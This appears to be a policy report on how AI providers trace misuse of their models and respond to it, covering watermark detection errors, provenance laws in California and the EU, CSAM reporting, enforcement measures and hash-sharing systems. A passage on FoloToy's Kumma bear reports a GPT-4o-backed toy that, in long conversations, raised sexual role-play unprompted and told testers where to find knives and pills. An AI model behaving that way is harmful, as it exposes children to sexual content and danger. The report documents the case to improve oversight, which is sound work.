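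The detector can also find a watermark in text that has none. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) tested detectors that were meant to wrongly flag only 1% of unmarked text. SynthID's detector came close to that on general web text, but it wrongly flagged 34% of computer code, 20% of European Parliament proceedings and 11% of emails that staff at the energy company Enron wrote about two decades before ChatGPT. Another version of SynthID stayed at about 1% on all of these, so the problem may be fixable.

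Suppose a bank sends a provider 1,000 suspicious emails, 100 of which the provider's model wrote. If a detector finds all 100 but wrongly flags 11% of the other 900, it flags 199 emails, and about half of them came from the model. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the 900 instead, it would flag 109 emails, and about 92% of them would be from the model. A provider needs to measure the detector's errors on the kind of text it is investigating.

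*Watermarking* (2026) simulated the opposite mistake. Its detector wrongly ruled out about 10% of marked text when the text was fresh from the model, but between 80% and 99.8% under conditions meant to resemble real-world use. Letting the detector return "unsure" kept these errors within 10%. But when 40% of the text had changed, it confirmed the watermark in only 3% of marked texts, down from 88%, so a detector should usually return "unsure" for an edited letter.

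### Searching the provider's own records

A provider can also recognise its model's work without any mark in the file:

1. When the model makes a picture, the provider computes a fingerprint, which is a hash of the kind that still matches after small edits.
2. It stores the fingerprint with the time, the app operator's account and any safety identifier.
3. When someone reports a picture, the provider computes its fingerprint and searches for close matches.
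4. An investigator checks the best match, ideally against a stored copy of the output.

This method can show which customer's app requested the picture and which user code the request came from, so it is the most direct way to find the person responsible. It fails if the provider has deleted the record or never kept one, or if someone has changed the picture too much. For a model rented through a cloud host, the host may be the only company with records to search.

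Outsiders can't run this check, and a provider that may be sued has a reason not to search hard. An independent tester could generate images through ordinary customer accounts, lightly edit some, and see whether the provider finds them. There is little public evidence of how often such searches succeed.

#### The privacy cost

Tracing would be easier if providers kept every output, but the resulting archive would include people's family photos, medical images and private jokes, as well as fake nudes that victims want deleted. Storing only fingerprints of the outputs is less intrusive, but investigators then can't compare a reported picture with the original to rule out a false match.

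False matches also become more likely as the archive grows. If a model makes 1 million pictures a day and two unrelated pictures have a one-in-a-billion chance of matching, a search of 30 days' records has about a 3% chance of producing a false match. For a year's records, the chance is 1 − e^(−0.365), or about 31%.

Even fingerprints reduce anonymity, because anyone with a picture and access to the records can find out who made it. A government that dislikes a cartoon could demand the same search that would identify the maker of a fake nude.

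A third option is for the provider to put a unique code in each picture's provenance mark and store only that code, the operator's account and the safety identifier. The provider can then look up a marked picture without keeping the picture or a fingerprint of it. This works only if the code survives, but it avoids false matches between similar pictures.

The cost of storage is easiest to justify for apps that edit photos of real people. A provider could keep codes for six months and fingerprints for perhaps 90 days, and search them only for a specific picture that someone has reported. It should log every search, and tell customers with zero retention whether these records are an exception. In the earlier story, the office worker's colleague saw the picture after five weeks, by which time the provider's 30-day log had expired. If a mark had survived in the picture, she could still have used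 it to find out which provider to contact, and that provider might have used a 90-day record to find the app and the user's code.

### California's AI Transparency Act

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, and it took effect in August 2026. On September 30, a new law, SB 1000, replaced several of the act's main provisions, effective immediately. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the rules now cover anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. The original act covered only producers of systems with more than a million monthly users.

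Where technically feasible, a provider must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that its system creates or substantially alters. The disclosure must state or link to the provider's name, the system and its version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. It must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". The act doesn't require this disclosure for text.

The provider must offer a free tool that checks content for these disclosures, although it may use another company's tool. The provider can't keep or use personal information from the tool's users or their uploads beyond what the act strictly requires, which should reassure a victim who is nervous about uploading a picture. The tool generally can't reveal personal information it finds in the content, so it may identify the provider to the victim but not the person who made the picture.

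#### A customer that removes the marks

The original act required a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer had removed a system's ability to mark its outputs. SB 1000 instead gives a provider 72 hours to end the licence or notify the customer once it knows that an identifiable customer has modified the system in a way that breaks the act. A notified customer has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and must report back. If it doesn't report, or reports that it has done neither, the provider must tell the state attorney general. An app with unmarked outputs could therefore stay online for a week after the provider learns about it.

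The change protects customers who made an honest mistake. But Morrison Foerster notes that providers have no duty to monitor or investigate what customers do with a licensed system, so a provider that never checks may never have to act. A provider could check with little effort by making a few pictures in each large customer's app and running them through its own tool.

It is less clear what counts as modifying the system. An operator that retrains a model to stop marking pictures has clearly modified the system, but one that leaves the model alone and saves each picture without its label could argue that it has modified only the picture.

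#### Platforms and hosting sites

California will soon give distribution platforms duties too. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) applies to large platforms from January 1, 2027. According to CalMatters, they will have to detect provenance data and show it to users, and may not knowingly strip it from uploads. The mark removal that Rijsbosch and colleagues found would then be much harder to defend. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) also announced a new ban on deleting digital watermarks.

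### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their outputs in a machine-readable way. This requirement has applied since August 2, 2026, and providers of systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply. Under the Act, the app operator is often the system's provider, so it has a strong reason to choose a model that already marks its outputs. Businesses that publish deepfakes must also disclose them visibly, but people acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt.

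*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (European Commission, 2026) announced the final version of a voluntary code on June 10. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the EU's AI Board have since accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance. The code makes fingerprinting and logging optional. According to another firm, Freshfields, it calls for signed, time-stamped metadata and for watermarks in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Many fake invoices would be too short to meet that threshold for watermarking.

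According to IPTC, a standards body for the news media, companies that sign the code also promise not to deliberately remove existing metadata marks from content that users give their systems, where technically feasible. They must also forbid users to strip metadata from AI-generated content. Honest users will obey that rule, but it is unlikely to deter people who make fake nudes, since they have already broken more serious rules.

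The EU's rules aim to help people recognise AI-generated content, not find out who made it. Unlike California's act, Article 50 doesn't require a mark to name the company or include a unique identifier. An earlier draft of the code would have required a watermark that the public could read, but the final version makes such a watermark one of several options. A picture can therefore comply with Article 50 and still leave a victim unsure whom to contact.

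### Content that nobody can trace

The largest gap in tracing is pictures from open-weight models. The developer never sees the requests, so it has no record to search. It can build a watermark into the model's weights, but people who control the model may be able to remove it by retraining the model or changing the software around it. The first draft of the EU code suggested this kind of watermark, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. California's duty to notify customers also does little to help, because the developer often can't identify the people who downloaded its model.

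California will also prohibit sites that host models from distributing systems that don't comply with its marking rules, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*. This should increase the share of casual users whose pictures carry marks. But the ban won't affect models that people have already downloaded, and the operators of nudifier services have little reason to keep a mark that leads back to them.

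A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that a provider's model didn't make a picture. Suppose a hotline has 100 pictures, and one provider's model made 40 of them. If the watermark survives in 30 of the 40, then 70 pictures are unmarked, and the provider's model made ten of them (14%). If it survives in only ten, then 90 are unmarked, and the model made 30 of them (33%).

A missing mark doesn't show that a picture is a real photograph. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains that treating unmarked content as suspicious would make sense only if people applied provenance tools to everything, including ordinary photos. Until then, a victim of a fake nude shouldn't have to rebut the claim that the image must be real because it has no mark.

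A provider that finds no mark should tell the hotline that, and say whether it searched its records and how far back they go. It should not say that its model didn't make the picture unless those records are complete.

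## Responding to a confirmed case

A provider has confirmed a case when one of its staff has read the flagged material and ruled out innocent explanations. It then needs to save the evidence, judge how severe the abuse is, make any report the law requires, notify the app operator, choose a measure, hear any appeal and check whether the measure worked. The order matters because an operator that hears about the investigation too early can delete records and rewrite its advertisements. The provider can, however, refuse further requests of the same kind straight away.

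### Saving evidence and judging severity

OpenAI keeps default logs for up to 30 days, so an investigation that begins in the fourth week after an exchange could lose evidence before it ends. The investigator should stop the automatic deletion of the relevant prompts, outputs, account details and safety identifiers, and save copies of the app's public pages. Under zero retention, the operator may be the only one with the content. If the provider suspects the operator itself, it then has to rely on public pages, test requests made through the app, and its own counts of flags.

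The more severe the harm, the faster the provider should act. OpenAI tells developers to contact the emergency services if a child is in immediate danger, and a provider should do the same. It should cut off a nudification app on the day it confirms the case, because the app can harm new victims every hour it keeps running. It can take a few days to respond to the invoice fraud.

OpenAI advises developers to write a playbook that covers who reviews reports, how urgent cases reach senior staff, and who can act against a user. A provider's own playbook should also name someone who can suspend a large customer at the weekend.

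### Reporting child sexual abuse material

Under 18 U.S.C. 2258A, an online service that has actual knowledge of apparent CSAM must report it to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible. Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and the enticement of children. The service must keep the contents of its report for a year. For a first knowing and wilful failure to report, the maximum fine is $850,000 for a service with at least 100 million monthly users and $600,000 for a smaller one.

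AI-generated pictures count if they are indistinguishable from pictures of a real child, or if someone has altered a picture to show an identifiable child. Written stories about abuse do not count, but a conversation in which an adult tries to entice a real child would trigger a report.

The statute applies to services that let people communicate electronically and to services that offer the public computer storage or processing over a network. Congress wrote the second definition in 1986, but it fits a hosted model quite well, because the provider's computers process the customer's files. A provider that lets anyone with a credit card sign up would have a weak argument that it serves businesses and not the public. When an operator rents a model through Bedrock, AWS holds the traffic, so AWS is more likely to have the knowledge that triggers the duty.

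#### What a provider can put in its report

A provider that sees only API traffic can send NCMEC the file, the prompt, the time, the operator's name and perhaps a safety identifier. It usually lacks the user's email address and IP address, because the request came from the operator's server. NCMEC needs these details to work out which police force should receive the report. Without them, the police have to ask the operator, which may have deleted its records by then.

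As soon as the provider has reported the case, it should alert an operator it trusts. It should send the identifier and the time but not the picture, because sharing the picture could itself be a crime. The operator can then find the user, save the account records and file its own report, which the law is likely to require once the operator knows about the material. If the operator is a suspect, the provider should tell NCMEC instead of the operator and keep refusing the requests.

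OpenAI advises developers to register with NCMEC or a local hotline before they need to report anything, and to include network addresses and device identifiers in their reports. It also suggests that they watch for banned users who return and arrange for expert bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, to send them cases directly. OpenAI's free moderation tool has a category for sexual content involving minors, but this category covers only text, so a photo app that relied on it would miss abuse images. For images, OpenAI recommends hash matching and specialised classifiers. It describes this advice as a starting point, not a universal standard of care.

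#### Counting the reports

OpenAI sent NCMEC 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the first half of 2024. Across all sources, NCMEC received 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024, about 485,000 in the first half of 2025, and more than a million in 2025 as a whole.

These totals are a poor guide to how often people make abuse images with AI. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found the material in data it collected to train models. NCMEC could do little with them because Amazon did not disclose where the material came from. An increase at one company can also reflect more users or better detection. A better measure of a provider is how many of its reports contained enough detail for the police to act on.

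### Copies that are already online

Blocking a user doesn't remove pictures the user has already posted. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, requires platforms to remove intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including AI-generated ones, when they receive a valid request. Platforms have had to provide a process for these requests since May 19, 2026. A valid request must be signed, identify the picture and explain that the person did not consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these removal rules. The Act also makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child.

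The removal duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly carry material from their users, and to sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent. It doesn't cover a company that only sells access to a model, but a provider could become subject to it by adding a public feed of users' pictures to its own app. The Act doesn't require a platform to tell the model's provider about a removal, so the provider may never learn that its filter failed.

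The Act would help the office worker's colleague if the fake nude reached a public social network. It is less clear what she could demand from the encrypted messaging service, because the Act exempts email but doesn't clearly exempt private messages, and the service can't search for copies in messages it can't read. Civil-liberties groups object that the Act gives the person who posted a picture no right to contest its removal, so people could use false requests to suppress lawful images.

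A provider that hears from a victim should still help her. It can explain how to send a removal request, search its own records for the picture, and act against the user who made it. If the victim is under 18, it can also direct her to NCMEC's Take It Down service, which is separate from the law of the same name.

### Choosing a measure

| Measure | Reasons to choose it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
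| Warning with a deadline | The operator seems honest and can fix the problem itself | A dishonest operator gains time |
| Blocking one user | The evidence points to one person in an otherwise lawful app | The person may open a new account |
| Restricting a feature | The abuse depends on one function | Honest users lose that function too |
| Suspending the operator | The harm is grave and the provider can't isolate it, or the operator has ignored warnings | Every user loses the service, and the operator may change supplier |
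| Permanent removal | The app exists for the abuse, or the operator lied or evaded a suspension | A mistake is very costly, and the provider loses its leverage |

A provider can start with any response in the table, without giving a warning first. It should permanently remove the fashion-preview app at once, but send the writing tool's operator a warning and a list of suspicious codes.

Restricting a feature is useful when the operator is honest but one part of its app is dangerous. If users keep undressing people with a general photo editor, the provider can stop the app from editing bodies in uploaded photos but still let it remove backgrounds. This hurts honest users much less than a suspension, and the operator still has a reason to build a better filter.

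Suspension is often the right choice when the harm is serious but the facts are incomplete, because the provider can reverse it. Unlike permanent removal, it also gives the operator a strong incentive to fix the problem. But an operator whose product stops working may lose its customers within days, so the provider should set a date to review the decision.

The notice should name the rule that was broken, give examples with dates, and explain what action the provider is taking and how to appeal it. The provider should send the notice before acting if it is safe to wait, and otherwise when it acts. The notice can leave out details that would identify a victim or help someone evade the provider's filters.

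### Appeals and reinstatement

Someone who didn't make the original decision should hear the appeal and have the power to reverse it. An appeal would be pointless if the provider couldn't unblock the end user's code, as OpenAI says is currently the case for its safety identifiers. The operator can usually judge an end user's appeal better than the provider because it can check the person's account. The provider should hear appeals from operators itself, and quickly if a whole business has stopped.

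An operator that broke the rules may also ask to return. A promise to do better is weak evidence, so the provider should rerun the tests the app failed and confirm that it now passes. It should then watch the operator's traffic more closely for a few months. If the suspension was public, the provider should announce when it ends and what the operator changed.

### The FoloToy bear

Kumma is a $99 teddy bear with a speaker inside, sold by the Singapore-based company FoloToy. In 2025 it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, although owners could choose other models on a web page. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, bought Kumma and three other AI toys, one of which could not stay connected long enough to test. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

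In short conversations, Kumma tended to give a little information about a mature topic and then change the subject. Its safeguards broke down in conversations lasting between ten minutes and an hour. Running GPT-4o, it explained sexual practices in detail and, unprompted, brought up role-play between teachers and students and between parents and children. It also told the researchers where to find knives, pills and matches. Its instructions for lighting a match came from Mistral Large. Some news coverage mixed up the two models, but the difference matters for deciding which provider should have acted.

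The researchers thought a child was unlikely to ask about sex in the way they had. They also found that the two other working toys had better safeguards, even though at least one of them, Curio's stuffed rocket, also appeared to use OpenAI's technology. This suggests that a toy's safety depends a lot on what the operator adds to the model.

#### What happened, by date

- **November 13, 2025.** PIRG published its report.
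- **November 14.** PIRG announced that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended*. FoloToy had at first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but it then stopped selling all its toys, as reported by Landymore, in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught*.
- **November 20.** OpenAI gave NPR a fuller explanation, which appears in Veltman (2025), in *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn*. It cited its ban on exploiting, endangering or sexualising minors, and said that it monitors every developer that uses its API.
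- **Probably November 24.** FoloToy announced on a Monday that it was restarting sales after a "full week" of review. Its web page now offered two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Neither company would confirm that OpenAI had restored access, according to Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*.
- **Probably November 27.** The news agency AFP checked FoloToy's website on a Thursday and found Kumma on sale, now running on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The report appears in eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*.
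- **December.** FoloToy announced that PIRG had tested Kumma again and found it "better behaved", in FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families*.
- **March 2, 2026.** PIRG published a second investigation, whose date appears in Giese (2026), in *AI chatbots aren't for kids...so why are they in toys?*. OpenAI had told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, but FoloToy still advertised GPT-5.1, according to Landymore, in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*.

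The two late November dates are inferences. CNN reported on November 19 that Kumma was still sold out, so the Monday and Thursday were most likely in the following week. If those dates are right, FoloToy's page listed OpenAI's models a few days before AFP noticed the ByteDance service. FoloToy may have offered both at once, rather than switching to ByteDance and then back to OpenAI.

#### Whether OpenAI restored access

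OpenAI may never have restored FoloToy's access. The November report that it did relied on the list of models on FoloToy's web page, and OpenAI's later statement contradicts the report. Landymore describes several possible explanations. FoloToy may have falsely advertised GPT-5.1, opened a new account under another name, or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models. It might also have reached GPT-5.1 through a reseller or a cloud host.

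OpenAI could have investigated this for about $99. An employee could have bought a bear, selected GPT-5.1, spoken an unusual sentence to it and searched the API logs for that sentence. A match would have revealed which account was supplying the toy. If nothing matched, OpenAI could have asked its cloud partners to search their own records, or asked FoloToy to stop advertising the model.

OpenAI could have cleared up the confusion while keeping FoloToy's information confidential. It only needed to announce what FoloToy had to fix and whether its toys could still use any OpenAI model. Without that announcement, parents couldn't tell whether OpenAI had approved the repaired bear or FoloToy had evaded the ban.

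#### Why outsiders found the problem

OpenAI monitors its API, but a consumer group exposed the problem by testing four toys. One likely reason is that a detailed conversation about sex may be acceptable in an app for adults, so it would alarm only someone who knows that the customer sells teddy bears.

PIRG later found that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked new developers for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what they planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the companies' platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. Google prohibits developers from using its models in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys marketed as using them.

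OpenAI told PIRG that its rules require developers to keep minors safe, and that it gives developers tools to detect harmful content. PIRG objects that OpenAI doesn't let children under 13 use ChatGPT but leaves toymakers to make the same technology safe for them. A provider can reasonably leave that work only to a toymaker it has vetted. Asking every new customer whether its product is for children would take little effort, and the provider could use the answers to decide which traffic to check more strictly. A company could lie, but the provider would then be justified in removing it permanently.

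#### What the suspension achieved

The suspension and the publicity probably made the toy safer. The National (2025) reported that PIRG acknowledged FoloToy had made changes after its audit. It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from FoloToy's new safeguards and how much from replacing GPT-4o with newer models.

But Kumma was back on sale within about two weeks, apparently with a different model provider, and FoloToy says its toys do not rely on any single provider by default. Suspending such a company protects children only if the company fixes the product or its next provider insists on fixes, which is one reason for providers to consider warning each other.

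Outsiders were still finding similar faults a year later. In November 2026, *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) reported that a plush toy for three-year-olds had answered a question about sex with a reply meant for a self-harm crisis. Nobody could identify the toy's maker, so there was no operator to notify. A shop can still act in that situation. On December 3, *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) reported that Amazon was removing many AI toys and introducing strict safety checks for new ones.

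### A checklist for outsiders

A provider can't publish everything about a case, but a journalist, regulator or business customer can reasonably ask it these questions:

1. Who found the abuse, and how long did the provider take to act after the first credible warning?
2. Did it save the evidence before the logs expired and make every report the law required?
3. Why did it choose this measure, and how many honest users lost access?
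4. Could the operator or user appeal to someone new, and has anyone ever won such an appeal?
5. Is the measure still in force? If not, what did the operator change, and who tested it?
6. Has the provider checked whether the operator came back through another account, a reseller or a cloud host?

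## Sharing hashes and account signals between companies

When one company cuts somebody off, the abuse often moves to another company, as FoloToy's bear apparently moved to another model. Social networks have faced this problem for much longer than model providers have. A picture that one network deletes can reappear on another within minutes, and the person who posted it can open an account there too. Companies therefore exchange hashes of files they have removed and, less often, details of the people who posted them. But hash lists only match pictures that somebody has already found, so they miss new ones made by generative models.

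### How a computer recognises a copy

An exact hash, such as MD5 or SHA-256, identifies one file. Two different files almost never have the same hash. But if someone changes a single pixel in an image and saves it again, the new file has a completely different hash, so anyone can evade detection.

A perceptual hash describes roughly what a picture looks like, so similar pictures get similar hashes. Hypha's *Similarity at scale* places these hashes between exact matching, which is fast and strict, and machine-learning methods, which analyse a picture more deeply but need more computing power.

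PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009, is the most common perceptual hash for finding child abuse images. It was in use at 37 of the 57 companies that answered a survey for the Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025*. Microsoft licenses PhotoDNA but hasn't published its code, which makes it harder for abusers to evade and for outsiders to test. Meta took the opposite approach with PDQ, whose code anyone can download. Thirteen of the companies used PDQ, which works as follows:

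1. The software turns the picture grey, blurs it slightly and shrinks it to 64 by 64 pixels.
2. It describes the small picture as a mixture of patterns of light and dark, and keeps the 256 broadest patterns.
3. It writes a 1 for each pattern whose value is above the median and a 0 for each of the others. The result is a code of 256 bits.

Resizing or compressing a picture mostly affects fine detail, so it changes only a few of these bits. To compare two pictures, the software counts the bits that differ, a number called the Hamming distance. Companies often treat two pictures as a match if 31 or fewer of the 256 bits differ. *PDQ* (2026), the notes to a free version of the software, explains that the distance also stays low after minor edits, including cropping. Mirroring or heavy cropping can still raise the distance above 31.

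The table shows the first 16 bits of three invented codes.

| Picture | First 16 bits | Bits that differ from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original on the list | 1011 0010 1110 0101 | 0 |
| Resized copy | 1011 0110 1110 0101 | 1 |
| Newly generated picture | 0110 1011 0100 1101 | 8 |

If the remaining bits follow the same pattern, the resized copy differs from the original in 16 of 256 bits, so it matches. The new picture differs in 128 bits, the number expected by chance, so it doesn't match.

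A company can raise the threshold to catch more altered copies, but it will also catch more innocent pictures. If a platform checks 100 million uploads a day, and one innocent picture in a million resembles something on the list closely enough to match, the platform would get 100 false matches a day. *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026), from Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, would have large search engines weigh false matches against missed ones, record how they struck the balance, and review it at least every six months.

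Companies also need to use the same kind of hash, because a PhotoDNA code can't be compared with a PDQ code. This has been a particular problem for videos. NCMEC, Meta, Google and Thorn, a non-profit that builds child-safety tools, have been making different video hashes compatible with NCMEC's database. According to the Tech Coalition, the project had hashed more than 784,000 abuse videos by the end of 2025, including 435,000 that year.

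### Why lists miss newly generated pictures

Suppose someone uses a model to make 1,000 abuse pictures in an afternoon. None is on a hash list, because nobody else has seen them. If a hotline later finds 50 and adds their hashes, platforms can block copies of those 50 but not of the other 950. The person can also make another 1,000 much faster than the hotline can review them.

An altered photo can be a partial exception, because a picture that a model has changed only in part may still be close enough to the original to match it. But this helps only if the original is on a list, and the holiday photo the office worker uploaded was an ordinary picture. Adding it to a list would have blocked the colleague from sharing her own photo.

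Companies use classifiers to look for pictures that nobody has seen before. The number of Tech Coalition members using image classifiers to look for child abuse rose from 13 in 2022 to 41 in 2025. Because a classifier estimates what a picture shows instead of checking whether it is a copy of a known one, its results need more human review.

A hash list can still help a model provider check the images that users upload. Some people ask models to alter abuse images that are already in circulation, and a provider can use the list to recognise these before its model processes them. The provider will rarely find a match among its model's outputs.

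The provider could do more good by contributing hashes than by checking them. It sees an abusive output before anyone posts it, while a platform or hotline usually sees it afterwards. If the provider had confirmed the fake nude on the day the office worker made it and shared its hash, a social network could have blocked the first upload. The hash wouldn't have kept the picture out of the encrypted group chat.

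### Who adds entries and who checks them

Shared systems differ most in how thoroughly entries are checked before other companies rely on them. NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) run lists of child abuse material. StopNCII holds hashes of adults' intimate images, and the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, runs a database of terrorist content. Lantern also covers child abuse, but it includes information about accounts and web pages.

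| System | Who adds entries | Who checks them | What members must do | How mistakes come out | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCMEC | NCMEC, other hotlines and companies | NCMEC for its own list; companies for what they contribute | Report apparent CSAM they find; US law doesn't make them search | An outside firm audited NCMEC's own list | More than 784,000 videos, as well as images |
| IWF | IWF staff, partly from police files | An assessor, with checks by a second team | Subscribe to the list | Staff review existing entries | 3,224,085 hashes |
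| StopNCII | People shown in the images | Nobody in advance; platforms check matches | Review a match under their own rules | A platform can reject a match | 2 million images |
| GIFCT | Member companies and GIFCT | The contributor | Sign a sharing agreement and follow a code of conduct | Members comment; the contributor can remove an entry | About 2.4 million hashes |
| Lantern | Participating companies | The contributor before sharing, the recipient before acting | Pass a vetting process and an annual compliance review | The contributor can delete a signal | 983,602 signals shared in 2025 |

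#### Lists of child abuse material

IWF staff look at every picture on the hash list, grade its severity and record what it shows, and a separate team checks their decisions. Staff assessed 514,831 images and videos in 2025, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*. Of these, 317,101 were new to the list, and staff reviewed the rest to check or improve the information about them.

Age is often the hardest thing to judge. A 17-year-old may look like an adult, and the IWF can ask for a picture's removal only if it is certain the person is under 18. Britain's police database of abuse images helps because the police may already have identified the victim. The IWF says one such identification can lead to the removal of hundreds of web pages.

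Far fewer companies use the IWF's list than could. The IWF had 54 subscribing members in 2025, and 22 Tech Coalition members reported matching against the list.

NCMEC also lets companies contribute hashes. Google's *Transparency Report* explains that when Google finds new abuse material, it may hash the file for its own use. The report also counts the hashes Google contributes to NCMEC's database. Company contributions help the list grow quickly, but a recipient should check whether NCMEC or only the contributing company has reviewed an entry.

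#### StopNCII

StopNCII lets adults act before a platform has received an image. A person who fears that someone will post an intimate picture selects it on their phone or computer. The device calculates a hash of the picture and sends only the hash, so the victim doesn't have to show the picture to a stranger. If a matching picture appears on a participating platform, the platform's moderators judge it under their own rules, according to SWGfL, the British online-safety charity that runs the service.

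In late 2025, SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* reported that the number of protected images had risen by 97% in a year and that the service had supported more than 785,000 cases. The service's partners included Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Reddit, Snap, X, Bluesky and Microsoft's Bing. Meta also planned to start sharing hashes of intimate images it had removed, so victims would no longer have to submit everything themselves.

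Nobody at StopNCII sees the pictures, so a user could submit a news photo or an embarrassing picture of a politician. Ofcom's draft code deals with this by distinguishing verified hashes from unverified ones. When a picture first matches an unverified hash, the search engine would have to review the picture before treating it as illegal. It would also have to take reasonable steps to remove entries it found to be wrong.

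Another weakness is that victims need to know a picture exists and have a copy of it, which is a serious problem with AI-generated images. Mortimer's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025* recorded only 63 reports of people sharing synthetic sexual images that year, up from 58 in 2024. Mortimer, who works for SWGfL, thinks these numbers greatly understate the abuse because victims often don't know the images exist. The office worker's colleague could have used StopNCII only after somebody showed her the picture and gave her a copy.

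StopNCII also uses MD5, an exact hash, for videos, so anyone can evade it by re-saving a video at a different quality. Ofcom's draft code accepts exact matching when a company's database doesn't support perceptual matching for videos.

Britain is making this voluntary practice mandatory. Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) recommends that certain services use a database at least as good as StopNCII's. According to SWGfL, services were supposed to have measures against intimate image abuse in place by September 30, and those that don't use hash matching have to show that their alternative works. Mortimer reports that the new Crime and Policing Act also requires companies to hash these images and share the hashes, and creates a register of confirmed images. SWGfL campaigned for parts of this law and stands to gain users from it, but the register would address the lack of checking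 in SWGfL's own system.

#### GIFCT's terrorism database

GIFCT's database contains hashes of terrorist propaganda, videos that attackers made of their own violence, and a few documents such as manifestos. A company that removes one of these files can add its hash if the file meets GIFCT's published criteria. Other members then look for copies and decide under their own rules what to do with them.

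GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) lists about 2.4 million hashes in the database but only 408,000 distinct items, or roughly six hashes per item. Members added about 123,500 hashes during the year, but GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2024* had already reported 408,000 distinct items. Most of the growth therefore seems to have come from new versions of known material. The added hashes are useful when people keep editing an attack video to evade detection, but they don't mean that the database covers much more terrorist material.

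Terrorist content is also harder to judge than child abuse images. A news programme and a terrorist group may show the same clip for opposite purposes, but the clip's hash is the same in both cases. Tech Against Terrorism's *understanding hash list sizes* gives this dependence on context as one reason terrorism hash lists are relatively small. The organisation's archive holds 53,990 files, from which it has made 213,512 hashes.

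### How Lantern shares accounts and behaviour

Hashes are little help against a man who pretends to be a teenage girl and persuades children to send him pictures. Each picture is new, and the early conversations may contain no pictures. Lantern lets companies warn each other about the man's accounts.

In one case, signals shared through Lantern connected accounts that no hash list could have connected. Twitch reported activity to NCMEC and then shared signals about it, which led Meta to a British man's Facebook account. He also appeared to run an Instagram account in which he posed as a teenage girl and coerced boys into making sexual images. Public information suggested that he was head coach at a children's football academy. The British police later confirmed that they had arrested him, and he was on bail when the Tech Coalition described the case.

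Lantern began in 2023 with eight companies: Discord, Google, Mega, Meta, Quora, Roblox, Snap and Twitch. By the end of 2025 it had 31, including three financial institutions. Fifteen companies shared signals that year, up from eight in 2024, and 21 reported what they had done with signals they received. Eight companies, including Cloudflare, Zoom and OnlyFans, had enrolled but were not yet contributing regularly.

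A signal goes through several steps:

1. A company finds abuse on its own service, and one of its staff confirms it.
2. The company checks that the law, its own privacy policy and Lantern's rules let it share the information, and that sharing is necessary and proportionate.
3. It adds at least one label, such as one for grooming, and uploads the signal to ThreatExchange, a system that Meta built and provides free of charge.
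4. Other companies look for related activity on their own services. They may act only if they find a violation of their own rules.
5. They can report the result and upload anything new that they have found.

Lantern doesn't close accounts automatically. This protects people against false accusations, but it also limits how many signals companies can use, because a small team can't investigate nearly a million of them by hand. In 2025, 22 participants worked through a user interface, and only five had connected their own software to ThreatExchange. Four others hadn't finished setting up their access.

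#### What the million signals contain

Most of what companies share through Lantern looks more like a conventional blocklist than the British case.

| Type of signal in 2025 | Number | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 574,702 | 58% |
| Hashes | 369,230 | 38% |
| Keywords and prompts for generative AI | 32,729 | 3% |
| Account information | 6,941 | 0.7% |

The small last row contains much of what distinguishes Lantern from a hash list. Account information made up 96% of the signals about grooming and nearly 97% of those about sextortion, in which someone threatens to share a victim's sexual images. The Tech Coalition is worried that companies have been sharing less account information each year. It wants them to send several signals about each offender to make a match more likely.

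Account signals have also proved useful to companies that never see images. In a pilot with financial institutions, six organisations shared 1,935 signals that supported 108 investigations. Western Union said the sextortion leads were particularly useful because it receives very few from the police.

#### Why 8 actions per 100 signals is not a success rate

In 2025, companies reported that Lantern's signals had helped them act against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content. (The Tech Coalition's *2025 Transparency report*, a summary web page, swaps the last two numbers.) That is 76,928 actions for 983,602 signals, or about 8 per 100.

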